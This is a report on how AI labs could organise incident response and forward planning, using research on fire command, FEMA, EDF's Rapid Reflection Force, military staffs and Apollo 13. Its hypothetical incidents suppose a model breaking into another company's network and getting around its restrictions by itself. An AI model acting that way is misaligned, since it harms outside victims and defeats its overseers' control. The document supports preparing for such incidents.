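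The evidence for scarcity effects is weaker outside the original team's work. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 scarcity studies that could be run online, each with 2.5 times as many people as the original. Only four gave a significant result, and three of those four made people think about a shortage of money before a financial or consumer choice. In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022), the team withdrew one of the unsuccessful replications because its materials had differed from the original, ran it again, and noted that two of the 20 original findings had not been significant. The correction does not change the overall result. These failures mean that an AI lab should not set up a cell on the basis of tunneling theory alone. They don't refute tunneling in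 such a lab, because most of the studies only prompted people to think about scarcity, which is very different from six weeks of real overwork.

### Separate planners and appointed dissenters

The closest thing to a test of separate planning comes from research on multiteam systems, in which several teams pursue their own goals as well as a shared one. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems* (2013), Klodiana Lanaj and colleagues found that teams that did their own planning took more initiative and aimed higher. However, they also took excessive risks and failed to coordinate, and these losses outweighed the gains.

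A forward-looking cell is only partly comparable to a decentralised system. Every team in a decentralised system makes plans and acts on them, whereas a cell only advises, which should limit the risks it takes and the confusion it causes. But if the chief executive starts passing the cell's ideas directly to individual engineers, the lab will have two sources of plans, and the coordination losses become likely. The finding therefore supports sending any change the cell proposes through the incident commander.

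A cell is also supposed to challenge the responders' account of what happened. Wilkinson's thesis recommends outside challenge for Britain's strategic groups, and the obvious way for a lab to provide it is to appoint someone to argue the other side. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared an appointed critic with a person who sincerely disagreed. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. Listeners may discount an objection when they know someone was told to make it.

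This is a problem for any official contrary voice, because a lab can tell someone to argue a view but can't make them believe it. It can, however, choose people who already disagree. A safety researcher who argued before release that the model would do this, or one who thinks the stolen-account explanation is wrong, is a better candidate for the cell than a neutral manager told to be critical. The lab can also have the cell study the raw evidence before reading the responders' explanation, so that any disagreement it reports is its own. Nemeth's participants were not in an emergency, though, and the Navy experiment suggests that under stress even a sincere dissenter may give way to a senior colleague.

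### From an hour to several weeks

Simulations let researchers give the same emergency to many people and change one thing at a time, which real incidents never allow. They can also be realistic over short periods. In all three of Cohen-Hatton and Honey's experiments, commanders with standard training skipped planning in much the same way as those filmed at real incidents. That makes it reasonable to apply the results to the first hours of a lab's response, when a few people make quick decisions with little information.

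These experiments are a poorer guide to the third week of an incident. By then the responders have had time to plan, so the habit of going straight to action may matter less. But they are also tired, some have handed over to colleagues who were not there at the beginning, and the company has publicly defended its first explanation many times. The Welsh exercises covered three months of an imagined emergency in two days, so participants faced some of the later decisions without the accumulated fatigue. Incident commanders interviewed for *Prehospital major incident management* said their training had taught them procedures such as reporting and sorting casualties, but had not prepared them for the complexity of a real major incident or for how long they would have to keep going.

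The participants also differ from a lab's staff. Students playing for points have little to lose, and fire commanders have a lot of experience with fires, whereas the people handling a capability surprise face high stakes and have almost no experience of anything similar. There is little research on senior decision-makers. *Leading through Crisis* (2024), a systematic review of institutional decision-makers in emergencies, found only nine studies to include.

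A lab could run a more relevant experiment. It might give teams of engineers the same simulated incident and hide in the logs a sign that the next model will have the same fault. Some teams would practise the three questions beforehand, and others would set aside two members as a cell. The lab would measure how many teams found the sign and persuaded the person playing the chief executive to act on it, and how long containment took. If one approach raised the success rate from 20 to 60 percent, the lab would need about 23 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With eight people to a team, that is nearly 370 people, so several labs would probably have to run the exercise together.

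## Field evaluations of the Incident Command System

Commanders often skip planning under pressure, and the Incident Command System lets them delegate it to a planning section. If that section's staff reliably think beyond the next day or two, a lab could copy the system and would not need a separate cell.

### One turn of the planning cycle

FEMA's *Incident Action Planning Guide* (2012) divides the planning process into five phases. In the first, which takes place only once, responders find out what has happened and senior officials set the initial priorities. The other four repeat in every operational period.

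Suppose a model has broken into another company's network and the lab is working in 12-hour periods. The incident commander starts the cycle by setting objectives, such as blocking the model's access to outside systems by 6 p.m. The operations section works out how to do this and lists the people and equipment it needs. The planning section then assembles the written plan from the other sections' contributions and takes it to a planning meeting. Operations briefs the next shift. Supervisors check that shift's progress, and the commander uses what they learn to set the next objectives.

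In this cycle, the planners spend much of their time writing up decisions for the coming shift. FEMA calls the finished plan a "downward-looking" tool, meaning that it directs the people doing the work and is not mainly an assessment. Its objectives have to suit that purpose. According to FEMA's course on incident planning, a good objective gives the operations section something to act on and leaves out internal administration. The operations section can't settle whether to postpone the next model during a shift, so that decision has no obvious place in the plan.

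Operational periods lengthen over time, typically to a week or more once recovery becomes the main task. In the first days, though, even a 12-hour plan can be out of date before the shift ends. Riecker, who writes about emergency management, discusses a related complaint in *Learning From a 10-Year-Old Report*. Charles Bailey, a fire chief, complained that planners accept one early assessment of the situation and write a plan for it, whatever happens in the meantime. Riecker agrees that ICS courses teach this. At a lab, it could add to the problem Weick described, in which people commit themselves to their first explanation. If the 8 a.m. assessment is that an account was stolen, everyone on the next shift will have tasks based on that assumption.

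### Plans that reach further

FEMA has other plans for work that does not fit into one period.

| Plan | How far ahead it goes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident action plan | One operational period | Objectives and tasks for the next shift |
| Advanced operational plan | Typically three to seven days beyond the current period | People and equipment that take time to arrive |
| Functional plan | One period or several | A single problem, such as housing or electricity |
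| Incident strategic plan | To the end of the incident | Goals, milestones and the state of affairs that would count as success |

All four deal with the incident itself. Even the strategic plan, which sounds closest to a lab's long-range strategy, sets goals for where leaders want the response and recovery to be at particular times. A lab could write all four, and know whom it needed on a given day and when it hoped to restore its service, without anyone asking whether the next model will have the same fault.

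It is also unclear who has to write the longer plans. In *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System*, Stambler and Barbera (2015) compared the current system with the one California's fire agencies originally designed. They argue that successive revisions merged and simplified positions but dropped some of their essential tasks, including intermediate, long-range and contingency planning. The original had a Fire Behavior Prediction Unit whose job included looking further ahead. According to *Is ICS Missing an Essential Function*, Government Technology's summary of their case, nobody in the planning section is now responsible for detailed planning beyond the next operational period.

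This is consistent with FEMA's list of plans, because the manual can include a type of plan without giving anybody the job of starting one. A busy commander then has to think to ask for it. Stambler and Barbera's evidence is a history of how the guidance changed, so it can't show that teams under the original system planned further ahead in practice.

The Government Technology article describes the same gap at FEMA, which its author helped fill with an Advance Planning Unit. The unit forecast figures such as the number of people in shelters, so that operations staff could see what federal help they would need. It also wrote contingency plans. When a hurricane threatened to disrupt relief work in the Virgin Islands, the unit identified ways to protect the staff and the points at which the official in charge would have to make a decision. It also planned demobilisation by asking each section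 when it expected to finish and how many people it could then release.

### FEMA's future planners

FEMA now has a Future Planning Unit, but it is in the agency's national coordination centre, away from the scene. FEMA's *National Incident Support Manual* divides the centre's planners into two units. The Current Planning Unit leads work on each day's plan and, in a large emergency, may also estimate what the country will need five to seven days ahead. The Future Planning Unit considers the long-term effects of every incident FEMA is managing and the chance that another will begin.

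That second task gives these planners a reason to think beyond current incidents. FEMA's example is replenishing depleted search teams and stockpiles, which may become a top priority for the centre even though it doesn't help with the current disaster. A lab could similarly ask whether it could handle a second incident next week with half its experts exhausted, and which of its other models could do what the model in the current incident did.

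The national centre gives its planners more time to plan by having a separate section track the situation. At the scene, the planning section both tracks the situation and writes the plan. Riecker, in *The EOC Incident Support Model*, describes the same separation for emergency operations centres generally and adds that planners there should look beyond the next operational period in any sizeable incident. A lab could easily apply this by having someone other than the planner maintain the incident timeline.

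FEMA's arrangement falls between two of those described for a lab, planning inside the response and a forward-looking cell. The Future Planning Unit doesn't work for the commander at the scene, but it belongs to a staff with urgent work of its own, such as getting supplies to the disaster area. Some of its members also help other sections write functional plans, which could easily draw them into the problems of the day. The manual describes how the unit is meant to work but offers no evidence that the unit has caught problems others missed.

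FEMA also does this work between disasters. *Incident Support Branch*, a page on the agency's website, describes a Future Planning section that analyses emerging threats for leaders and prepares timelines and checklists to help them make decisions. A permanent group like this has an advantage over a cell that a lab assembles once an incident begins, because its members already know the hazards and the people they will advise.

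American wildfire agencies can place the planner in different parts of the organisation. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Strategic Operational Planner* describes a specialist who develops the course of action for long-lasting fires. That person may join the incident team, in planning, operations or command, or may work separately from it with the agency administrator. A lab could copy this by training a few people for the role and deciding where to put them when an incident begins.

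The position dates from 2009, according to *Strategic operations planning*, and replaced two earlier ones. Agencies had traditionally used such planners on very long fires and on fires they let burn for the good of the land, and only later used them on fires that crews were trying to put out. Agencies thus first adopted long-range planning where they had time for it, and a lab may likewise find it easier to start with a slow incident than with an intrusion in progress.

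### What the surveys and case studies measured

Governments adopted the Incident Command System (ICS) faster than researchers evaluated it. *An Analysis of the Incident Command System* (Chang, 2015) explains that American states and localities had to adopt ICS to receive federal money for emergency preparedness. Federal agencies are under similar rules. The Department of the Interior must still use the national incident system, according to its *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026). The popularity of ICS is therefore weak evidence that it works. Chang also found that most discussion of ICS weighed its pros and cons, and that little of it was based on data.

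The most frequent users of ICS like it. In *The Incident Command System*, Cole (2000) surveyed current and recent senior members of California's 17 major incident teams, and 122 of the 206 replied. On average, the respondents had used ICS for 17.7 years and worked on 14.5 major incidents, each lasting at least three operational periods. They rated 16 features from 1 (a great weakness) to 10 (a great strength).

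| Feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Predefined hierarchy | 8.80 |
| Structure that expands and contracts as needed | 8.70 |
| Incident action plans | 8.68 |
| Decision-making process | 7.67 |
| Handing over command | 7.50 |
| Working with non-government organisations | 6.27 |
| Agreement on changes to the system | 6.23 |

Even the lowest average was above the midpoint of 5.5. None of the 16 features involved looking beyond the next period, so the high rating for action plans only shows that experienced commanders value having a plan for the shift. The commanders had also made their careers in the system they were judging, and Cole had served on one of these teams. The lower rating for work with outside organisations matters to a lab because in a serious incident it may have to coordinate with a cloud provider, several victims and a government agency, none of them trained in the lab's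 procedures.

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, drew on material from nine disasters to which FEMA sent urban search and rescue teams. They concluded that ICS is a partial solution. It worked best when its users belonged to the same community, the demands were routine for them, and there was little "emergence", meaning new groups and ways of working that people improvise during a disaster.

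A lab dealing with criminals who use its model to write malware may meet all three conditions. Its security staff know one another, have banned accounts many times, and can follow the usual procedure. A capability surprise probably fails at least two of the conditions, because nobody has a routine for it and the lab may have to assemble researchers, lawyers and security engineers who have never worked on an incident together. These findings suggest that ICS would help least with the kind of incident that raises the hardest long-range questions.

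Buck and colleagues also considered reconstruction, recovery and mitigation, the disaster-management work closest to a lab's long-range safety work. They argued that ICS has general limits as a model for all disaster management, and that the federal attempt to make it one would probably not succeed as intended. For longer-term work, this was a prediction based on what they had learned from search and rescue, not something they observed.

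Chang partly explains why assessments of ICS differ so much. Many critics based their views on case studies of disasters and catastrophes, while some supporters relied on their own experience of using the system. To find out how rigid ICS is, Chang analysed two official documents and three online courses, then held 28 interviews. Chang found that the system combines strict hierarchy with considerable flexibility, and that nine choices responders make determine which of the two prevails. The interviews covered matters such as who makes decisions, how many people each supervisor has and how to manage volunteers, but how far ahead anyone planned was not a main topic.

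### Planning in 50 exercises

*Twenty Challenges in Incident Planning* (Karagiannis and Synolakis, 2017) provides the best evidence on planning ahead. The two researchers observed emergency managers in 50 disaster exercises in Greece, France and Malta between 2000 and 2015, and at least one of them helped design and run each exercise. The scenarios included an earthquake, a tsunami and a release of hazardous materials. Actors playing journalists asked how many people had died, to test what the planners knew, and actors playing senior officials asked for alternative courses of action. The researchers interviewed the planners afterwards and recorded 160 cases in which part of the planning was especially difficult, went badly or needed improvement.

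The three countries organise emergency response differently, and Greece doesn't require a single joint command, so this is evidence about planning during incidents in general more than about the American system. But the planning process is much the same. Planners assess the situation, work out what it requires, develop one or more courses of action and submit them for approval. Before submitting a course of action, they are supposed to analyse its likely consequences and what could go wrong.

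In about a third of the exercises, planners skipped that analysis because they had too little time. In one exercise, officials evacuated an area in the path of toxic gas but did not order the shelters to open until the first evacuees reached them. In others, planners rushed the analysis. One team put its command post inside a toxic plume, and another put its base a few metres from the beach during a tsunami, although both had suitable hazard maps.

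These planners were missing consequences only hours away. People under the same pressure would be unlikely to do better with consequences a year away, unless someone took over their other work. In more than a quarter of the exercises, managers also missed or underestimated what the response itself would need, such as tents and beds for a camp. At a lab, the equivalent might be engineers to relieve the first shift, or storage for logs that the system would otherwise delete after a week.

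Decision-makers did not benefit from foresight when they would not act on it. In one exercise, officials delayed a tsunami warning until after the first wave had arrived. In another, cruise ship passengers fell ill with symptoms that had several possible causes, and the managers ordered tests but did nothing else until the results came back. An AI lab could do the same if it waited for a complete technical explanation before restricting a model. A preset rule might help, such as closing access to the model at noon unless investigators have ruled out a fault in it by then.

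Karagiannis and Synolakis also found that decisions took longer with each additional organisation that had to take part. This supports letting a cell advise on decisions without needing its approval, because requiring approval would delay every urgent decision until the cell agreed.

Some planners did much better, even without a separate team. They made estimates when information was missing, kept checking their assumptions, and revised the plan as facts came in. They consistently produced more suitable plans in less time. Plans also achieved more, and sooner, when managers compared several options if time allowed and concentrated on one or two if it did not. A lab could ask its planners to write down each assumption with the time at which someone will check it. An entry such as "we assume only one model is affected; check by 4 p.m." would take a minute to write and could lead someone to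 ask a question that nobody had time for in the morning.

Distance from the scene seems to have helped with some parts of planning but not all. About a fifth of the sample involved planners who supported the response from a coordination centre or a similar position. These planners accounted for one of the 49 problems in assessing the situation and seven of the 50 in working out what it required, compared with about ten of each if problems had been evenly spread. Like planners at the scene, they most often had trouble identifying what the response itself would require. In developing and approving courses of action, their most frequent difficulties were unclear responsibilities and slow decisions, which are also among the likely drawbacks of a cell. Many of these exercises moved more slowly, though, and that may explain the difference better than the planners' location does.

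The frequencies partly reflect what the researchers chose to test, because they deliberately created difficulties, such as missing documents and late reports, and changed them from one exercise to the next. They did not compare teams that had a separate planner with teams that had none.

### The case for one chain of command

ICS was created in response to the California fires of September 1970, when responders had many chains of command. The fires overwhelmed the state's fire service, and dozens of agencies responded, each with its own procedures, radio codes and names for equipment. Cole recounts that fire engines from the north of the state passed engines from the south on the same motorway, each on its way to a fire hundreds of miles from home. The fires killed 16 people and destroyed 885 homes. *Lessons We Don't Learn* lists fractured command among the failures that keep recurring in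 major incidents and that responders can predict beforehand.

Cole quotes the management writer Peter Drucker on why hierarchy matters in an emergency: "If the ship goes down, the captain does not call a meeting". A lab without a single person in charge could quickly get into trouble. For example, the commander might want to keep a misbehaving model running in isolation so that engineers can trace what it did, while a cell persuades the chief executive to shut it down. An engineer who receives both orders may destroy the evidence or leave the model connected.

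This is a strong argument against giving a cell authority over responders. It is much weaker against a cell that only advises, because the agencies of 1970 were all sending out fire engines, not just giving advice. But advice can turn into orders. Cole's review of earlier criticism includes the case of a fire chief who gave orders as an "advisor" for an hour and a half before formally taking command. A chief executive who joins the response could easily do the same, perhaps relying on the cell's memo.

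ICS is also less rigid than its organisation chart suggests. In a report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Moynihan describes it as a "hierarchical network", in which a central command helps manage separate organisations with a shared goal. Bigley and Roberts (2001), whose work Chang summarises, analysed the daily operations of fire departments and concluded that responders can adjust the hierarchy, which makes the system flexible and reliable in complex situations. On this view, the commander can easily supply the missing long-range planner by opening a unit for the purpose.

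That answer works only if the commander notices the need for such a unit, probably at the busiest point of the incident. A lab could remove this dependence by opening the unit automatically in any capability surprise or any incident longer than two operational periods. It should also be careful about assuming that its staff will be as adaptable as firefighters, who practise the system every day.

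Seibel (2016), in *Missing the mark*, raises a related objection to the critics of ICS. Seibel argues that first responders often don't understand the system or their part in it, and that nobody can judge its effectiveness until responders are properly trained. This is a fair point about the evaluations, but if fire, police and ambulance crews struggle to learn the system from online courses, machine-learning researchers who take the same courses and then face one serious incident a year are unlikely to do better.

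### The software industry's version

Software companies have adapted ICS for service outages. Google's published version keeps the features that California's commanders rated highest, including clear roles and a structure that grows with the incident. Besides the commander, it has an operations lead in charge of all changes to the system and a communications lead who regularly updates both the response team and everyone else. Updating the team restores a function that Stambler and Barbera think ICS lost, since the ICS information officer once also served people inside the response but now deals mainly with the public.

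Google changed the planning role more, merging it with duties that ICS gives to logistics, so its planners order dinner as well as file bug reports. They still track the state of the response, but Google left out the forecasts, the plan for the next several days and the strategic plan.

That makes sense for an ordinary outage. Most outages end within hours, and a bug report can wait a few days. Outages also fit the conditions that Buck and colleagues identified, because the responders work for one company and deal with similar faults every week. But an AI incident may look like an outage at first. An automatic alert wakes an engineer, who opens an incident in the usual way, and the company assigns its usual roles. If the model turns out to have got around its restrictions by itself, nobody in those roles is responsible for asking whether next week's release should go ahead.

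A lab that already uses the software version could add a planner who has a written planning horizon and no chores, and who does the three jobs of FEMA's Advance Planning Unit. The planner would forecast, for example, how many customers might find the same weakness by Friday, and would prepare for the possibility that a second model has it. The third job, demobilisation planning, may be the most useful for protecting long-range work. Each team lead would say when they expect to release the researchers they have borrowed, so the head of the strategy team could plan around that date and object if it slipped.

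## Separate thinking teams in French industry, military staffs and spaceflight

A planner inside the response works for the incident commander, even when planning far ahead. Some organisations have instead separated the people who think ahead from those running the response. The French electricity company EDF set up a small advisory cell, armed forces keep permanent planning staffs, and NASA took a whole team of flight controllers off shift for a few days in April 1970.

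### The Rapid Reflection Force

The Rapid Reflection Force, the most developed model of a forward-looking cell, began as a plan for a European think tank. Three months after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Boin and Lagadec (2005), in *Building Crisis Management Capacity in Europe*, complained that many Western leaders had first played down the disaster and then over-reacted when they were criticised. They blamed preparation that gives leaders ready-made answers instead of teaching them to ask questions. They proposed a think tank, organised as a network, that could quickly assemble advisers in a crisis.

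According to Lagadec (2026), EDF adopted the idea as an in-house team in 2005, and its leaders endorsed it after the first test, a flu pandemic exercise. The first executive to try it thought it would stop managers from having their "nose on the handlebars", a French expression for being too busy with immediate tasks to see the wider situation. The team works alongside EDF's other crisis teams for operations, communication, logistics and top management.

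Lagadec (2010), in *La force de réflexion rapide*, traces the design of the Rapid Reflection Force to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's military advisers wanted air strikes and an invasion, but he asked a group of senior officials and experienced outsiders, known as ExComm, to work out other options. He stayed away from some of the discussions to avoid biasing them. The group produced the naval blockade he chose. Lagadec kept the early start, the separation and the freedom to propose odd ideas, but changed the membership. ExComm included heads of the departments handling the crisis, and Lagadec thought such people would bring their disputes with them, so members of a Rapid Reflection Force have no decisions of their own to make during the crisis. The Welsh exercises give this change some support, because officials rarely considered alternatives while they also had to decide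 on an evacuation.

The cell has no command authority either, and the decision-maker alone chooses what to do. *Force de réflexion rapide projetable* (Lagadec, Langlois and Riehl, 2024) describes it as a team that works at high speed alongside the crisis but not in it.

### Four questions

A Rapid Reflection Force works through four questions, the first of which is what the crisis is really about. Members keep asking it because the first diagnosis may be wrong or the crisis may change. Lagadec's *A New Cosmology of Risks and Crises* cites Thad Allen, the US admiral who arrived in Louisiana some ten days after Hurricane Katrina and found people still treating it as an ordinary hurricane.

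Next, the cell looks for traps. Lagadec gives the example of BP's chief executive, who said during the 2010 oil spill that its environmental effects would be very minor. In *Stepping back to discern systemic issues*, Lagadec adds tempting short-term victories that lead to a later defeat, such as rich countries solving only their own vaccine shortages. At a lab, the trap might be blocking the exact prompt that journalists have published and announcing that the problem is over, when a slightly different prompt still works.

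The cell also asks which people and organisations now matter. Leaders tend to think of official bodies and realise too late that they left out family doctors, mayors or local associations. A lab that has called its lawyers and the government might forget the volunteers who maintain the software its model attacked, or a competitor whose model can probably do the same thing.

Finally, the members propose a combination of initiatives, meaning one or a few actions that could change the course of the crisis. They don't try to collect all the available information first. A lab's cell might suggest giving competitors the technical signs of the attack that same day so they can check their own models.

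These questions cover more than the three that British fire commanders learned, but they mainly help manage the present crisis. None is about which decisions for next year should change, although Lagadec and his co-authors want the cell to consider the long term. A lab that copied the list could respond better to the incident and still train its next model according to the old plan. It would need a fifth question, such as "What have we learned that should change a decision in the next six months?"

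Lagadec's 2026 article recommends using such a cell for long-term steering as well as accidents. It lists the security threat from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model among the shocks that ordinary crisis management is no longer suited to. A permanent cell with this role would be close to a standing strategy team.

### Who joins, and who has to listen

Lagadec recommends a core of 5 to 10 people, drawn from a pool of 15 to 20 in a large organisation. EDF employs well over 100,000 people, so it could easily spare them. In the invented incident with 40 interchangeable responders, moving five of them to a cell would delay containment by about 7 hours, and moving ten by nearly 17.

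The delay would be smaller if most members came from outside the response, which Lagadec's criteria allow. Members have their own specialities but work as generalists. They should differ in experience, stay calm when familiar rules stop working, and turn vague worries into short, practical proposals. A lab could combine a policy researcher, a security specialist from another product and someone who has run a public health emergency. The cell would still need at least one person who understands the model, because otherwise it could not tell which worries were plausible.

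Members train by studying real crises in depth and working through scenarios they write themselves. They also practise working with people they may not know, on sensitive subjects and with very little information. Lagadec would exclude anyone arrogant, because the work is already hard and arrogance would add another source of conflict.

Leaders need training too. They have to listen when the cell raises something, ask it for help with unusual questions, and keep making the decisions themselves. The other crisis teams must also know what the cell is for. Otherwise, Lagadec warns, their members will conclude that "they think I do my job badly". *USA Today* had a similar problem when its executives treated the separate online service as a competitor. A lab could reduce the resentment by having its incident commanders and likely cell members swap roles in exercises.

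Some of the conditions are unrealistic. Lagadec and colleagues require the cell to be entirely free of human biases, which no selection method can achieve. Having so many conditions also makes the model hard to test, because if a cell fails, its supporters can always say that the members had too little training or that the chief executive wasn't ready to listen. A lab that wants to learn from a trial should decide beforehand what result would lead it to drop the cell.

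The 2024 paper also proposes a deployable version, in which an organisation would keep a trained pool, choose the members who best suit the crisis, and send them to the local decision-maker as quickly as possible. They would work remotely until they could travel. A very complex crisis might justify a second cell for the central leadership. Travel matters less to a lab, whose staff can read the same logs from anywhere. Choosing members after the type of incident is known could be more useful, because a lab needs different people for a biological capability than for a break-in. A second cell looks harder to justify, since it would compete for the same few experts and produce a third account of events. A regulator could use the deployable version to place two or three of its own people beside a lab's executives.

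### What happened at EDF

The most specific evidence that the Rapid Reflection Force can help comes from a September 2007 exercise described by Lagadec and Topper in *How Crises Model the Modern World*. EDF simulated a breakdown of its information systems. Nobody could tell whether the cause was a terrorist attack on the whole country or a local problem, and each would have required a very different response from executives. The Rapid Reflection Force was the first to work out that the cause was poor protection at a single site. EDF then needed a communication strategy that fit that finding.

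A lab could easily face a choice like that. If a model attacked because one test was badly configured, the lab should fix the test and tell the victims. If every copy of the model would behave the same way, the lab may have to withdraw the product. A separate team that reached the right answer a few hours earlier could keep the lab from making a false public statement.

One exercise can't show how often this would happen. Lagadec and Topper do not say how much faster the cell was than the other teams, and EDF did not run the same exercise without a cell. The designers also wrote the exercise's answer, whereas the cause of a real incident may be disputed for months.

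The real cases are less informative. Lagadec and Topper list three employee suicides at EDF's Chinon nuclear plant, between August 2006 and February 2007, among the circumstances that show the cell's value, but they don't describe what the cell did. They also say it helped EDF's communication staff on numerous occasions, but give no details.

Pierre Béroux, Xavier Guilhou and Lagadec reported on EDF's experience in two magazine articles, published in 2007 and 2008. In the second, *Rapid Reflection Forces put to the reality test*, they called the cell a "pivotal tool" for senior managers facing risks and crises. In *A New Cosmology of Risks and Crises*, Lagadec cites both articles for three ways the cell helped executives: it warned them that a crisis had begun, rechecked the organisation's response and proposed new initiatives. This summary gives no figures for correct warnings, false alarms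 or rejected proposals.

All these accounts come from people with a stake in the idea. Lagadec helped invent it, Béroux worked at EDF, and Guilhou, a consultant, helped Lagadec put it into practice. They had access that an outsider would lack, and they may well be right. But nobody independent of them appears to have published an evaluation, and Lagadec and Topper accept that feedback will become significant only after the idea has been used on a large scale.

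That has not happened. The operator of Paris's airports used a similar process in 2006, and Lagadec and Topper mention training for Belgium's railways and in Switzerland. But in 2021 Lagadec wrote that organisations rarely adopt the approach, because it goes against human nature. They may also have considered it and decided it wasn't worth the staff it would need. In 2026 Lagadec's example of a successful test was still the pandemic exercise from the beginning.

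EDF's experience therefore gives a lab a tested job description for such a cell, but little measured evidence of its benefit. Lagadec (2022), in *Risques sur la fourniture d'électricité un pas de plus est requis*, recommended these cells for possible power shortages and expected them to be particularly useful if events went beyond what planners had assumed. By that standard, a lab should form a cell when a model shows unexpected capabilities, and leave routine work such as banning fraudulent accounts to its usual staff.

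### Military staffs

Armed forces separate people mainly by how far ahead they look. In a large American headquarters, the current operations staff run today's fighting. The future operations staff prepare changes to the operation under way, and the plans staff work on the next operation. Officers often summarise the three jobs as "what is", "what if" and "what's next".

How far ahead each part of a military staff looks depends on the size of the headquarters and the pace of events. Current operations may cover the next day or two and future operations the several days after that, while plans can reach weeks or months ahead. Planners prepare alternatives, called "branches", in case the present operation does not go as expected, and operations that could follow it, called "sequels".

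Suppose a lab has cut off all access to a misbehaving model. Its current operations team would check that the block is holding. The future operations team would write a branch in case a customer has kept a copy. The plans team would write one sequel for restoring the service with new safeguards and another for retiring the model. If the lab has to retire the model, it can then start from a plan that the team had time to think through.

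The handover is the part of the system most useful to a lab. When a plan is nearly due, the planners brief the people who will carry it out and answer their questions. From an agreed point, the current operations team is responsible for the plan and makes any later changes, while the planners turn to the next problem. Sometimes a planner moves with the plan for a while to explain the reasons behind it.

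This handover avoids two dangers of having a second team. Engineers do not receive competing instructions, because each plan has only one owner at a time, and the planners do not start running the response themselves, because their part has a definite end. But if the situation changes after the planners write the plan, current operations may inherit one that is out of date. The incident commander could guard against this by checking that the planners' written assumptions still hold before accepting the plan.

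Military planners are less independent than a Rapid Reflection Force, because all three staffs work for the same commander. They have time to think and are well placed to ask what happens if the present plan fails. But they have no separate route to the commander's superiors, so they are less well placed to tell them that the objective is wrong.

The arrangement also takes a lot of people. Small units such as battalions usually combine planning with operations, and a lab with 40 responders is closer in size to those units than to a division's headquarters. It could probably spare one or two planners, but not enough people for three staffs. Armies' long use of the arrangement is only moderate evidence that it works, since they rarely test one staff structure against another and officers spend years learning to work in the one they have.

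### Apollo 13

On 13 April 1970, almost 56 hours into the Apollo 13 mission to the Moon, an oxygen tank exploded and crippled the spacecraft. The three astronauts moved into the lunar module and shut down the command module to save its batteries. They would need the command module again to re-enter the atmosphere, because it had the only heat shield. Nobody had ever restarted a command module in space after a complete shutdown.

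NASA had four teams of flight controllers for Apollo 13. Gene Kranz's White Team was on duty when the explosion happened, and another team took over the consoles soon afterwards. Kranz then took the White Team out of the rotation to prepare for re-entry with the help of extra specialists, while the other three teams kept the spacecraft running. Engineers elsewhere dealt with urgent problems such as the build-up of carbon dioxide.

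The White Team had to find an order for restarting the command module's systems that the batteries could support. Astronauts on the ground tried the steps in simulators. By NASA's account, controllers wrote the procedures in three days instead of the usual three months. They read the checklist to the crew by radio the evening before re-entry, and the White Team returned to the consoles for the landing on 17 April.

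NASA thus took some of its best people off the immediate emergency while three lives were at stake, and the later task went well. It could spare them because three other teams could cover the day in eight-hour shifts. The White Team also carried out its own plan, so it didn't have to hand the checklist over to other controllers who might have misunderstood it.

Apollo 13 supports using a separate team for a later task that everybody knows about. The crew would have died without a restart procedure, so Kranz did not have to persuade anyone that the work mattered. The White Team also knew its deadline and could test its answer. An AI lab has some similar tasks, such as working out how to safely bring back a model it has shut down, or deciding whether to postpone a release due in nine days. Apollo 13 offers little evidence about using a separate team to look for faults in the next model that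 nobody has noticed yet.

### Choices in designing a cell

The three arrangements differ in most of what a lab would have to decide.

| Choice | Rapid Reflection Force | Military plans staff | Apollo 13's White Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Advises the top decision-maker | Drafts plans for the commander to approve | Wrote the restart procedure, then ran re-entry |
| Access to information | Place in the crisis centre, or a remote link | The headquarters' own reports | Flight data, specialists and simulators |
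| Size | 5–10, from a pool of 15–20 | Depends on the headquarters | One of four shifts, plus specialists |
| Start | As early as possible | Already in place | Within hours of the explosion |
| Rotation | Pool can relieve the core | Planners stay on plans | Off shift until re-entry |
| Output | Questions, scenarios and proposals | Plans, with branches and sequels | A tested checklist |
| Closing date | None fixed | Handover of each plan | Re-entry |

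Advice from a team without authority is easy to ignore. NASA's debris team on the 2003 Columbia flight had no established reporting line to the managers who could act. An AI developer's chief executive could agree to answer each of the cell's recommendations in writing within a day, even if the answer is no.

With read-only access to the incident log and raw evidence, the cell could answer most of its own questions and save the rest for one named responder at two fixed times a day. It should also have access to the release schedule and training plans, because they contain the decisions it is there to protect.

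For most labs, three people may be enough: one who understands the model, one who knows which strategic decisions are coming up, and one from outside the team that built the model. The last two can start immediately, since they are hardly needed for containment. The model expert could join after the first day.

Once the expert has joined, the commander should need the chief executive's agreement to borrow them back. In an incident that lasts weeks, the lab could replace one member at a time, so somebody always remembers the early evidence and somebody else sees it fresh. Anyone who has written a restart plan should help carry it out, as the White Team did.

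The form of the output depends on the task. A restart needs a tested checklist, while a possible fault in the next model needs a short memo with the evidence, the decision at risk and the last date the lab can change that decision. Lagadec wants scenarios to reach leaders at the pace of the crisis and the cell to hear immediately how leaders received them. A lab could add a probability to each warning and later record whether the warning was right. After several incidents or exercises, it would have figures on the accuracy of its warnings, which EDF's accounts lack.

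A closing date keeps the cell from taking on incident response work or becoming another permanent committee. The date can follow from the task, as it did for the Finnish group that planned the exit from pandemic restrictions in 2020. For open-ended questions, the lab could set a two-week limit and require the chief executive's approval to extend it. When the cell closes, each unanswered question should go to a named person on the standing strategy team, with a deadline.

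## Emergency practice in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark

Fire services and governments in the Nordic countries have also had to decide who looks ahead during an emergency, and several public inquiries have examined how they did. The four countries do not all use the same model.

| Country | Main arrangement | Where it sits | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Constant "overall command" of the fire and rescue service | Above the commander of any one incident | Fire inquiries, inspections and a court case |
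| Norway | The proactive method, which asks early how bad the event could become | Inside the response | Guides to the method, and two commissions on how crises went |
| Finland | A temporary group that planned the exit from Covid restrictions | Beside the response, reporting to the government | The plan and its dates |
| Denmark | A national operational staff | Between the agencies that respond | A parliamentary review of spring 2020 |

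### A fire that outgrew its command

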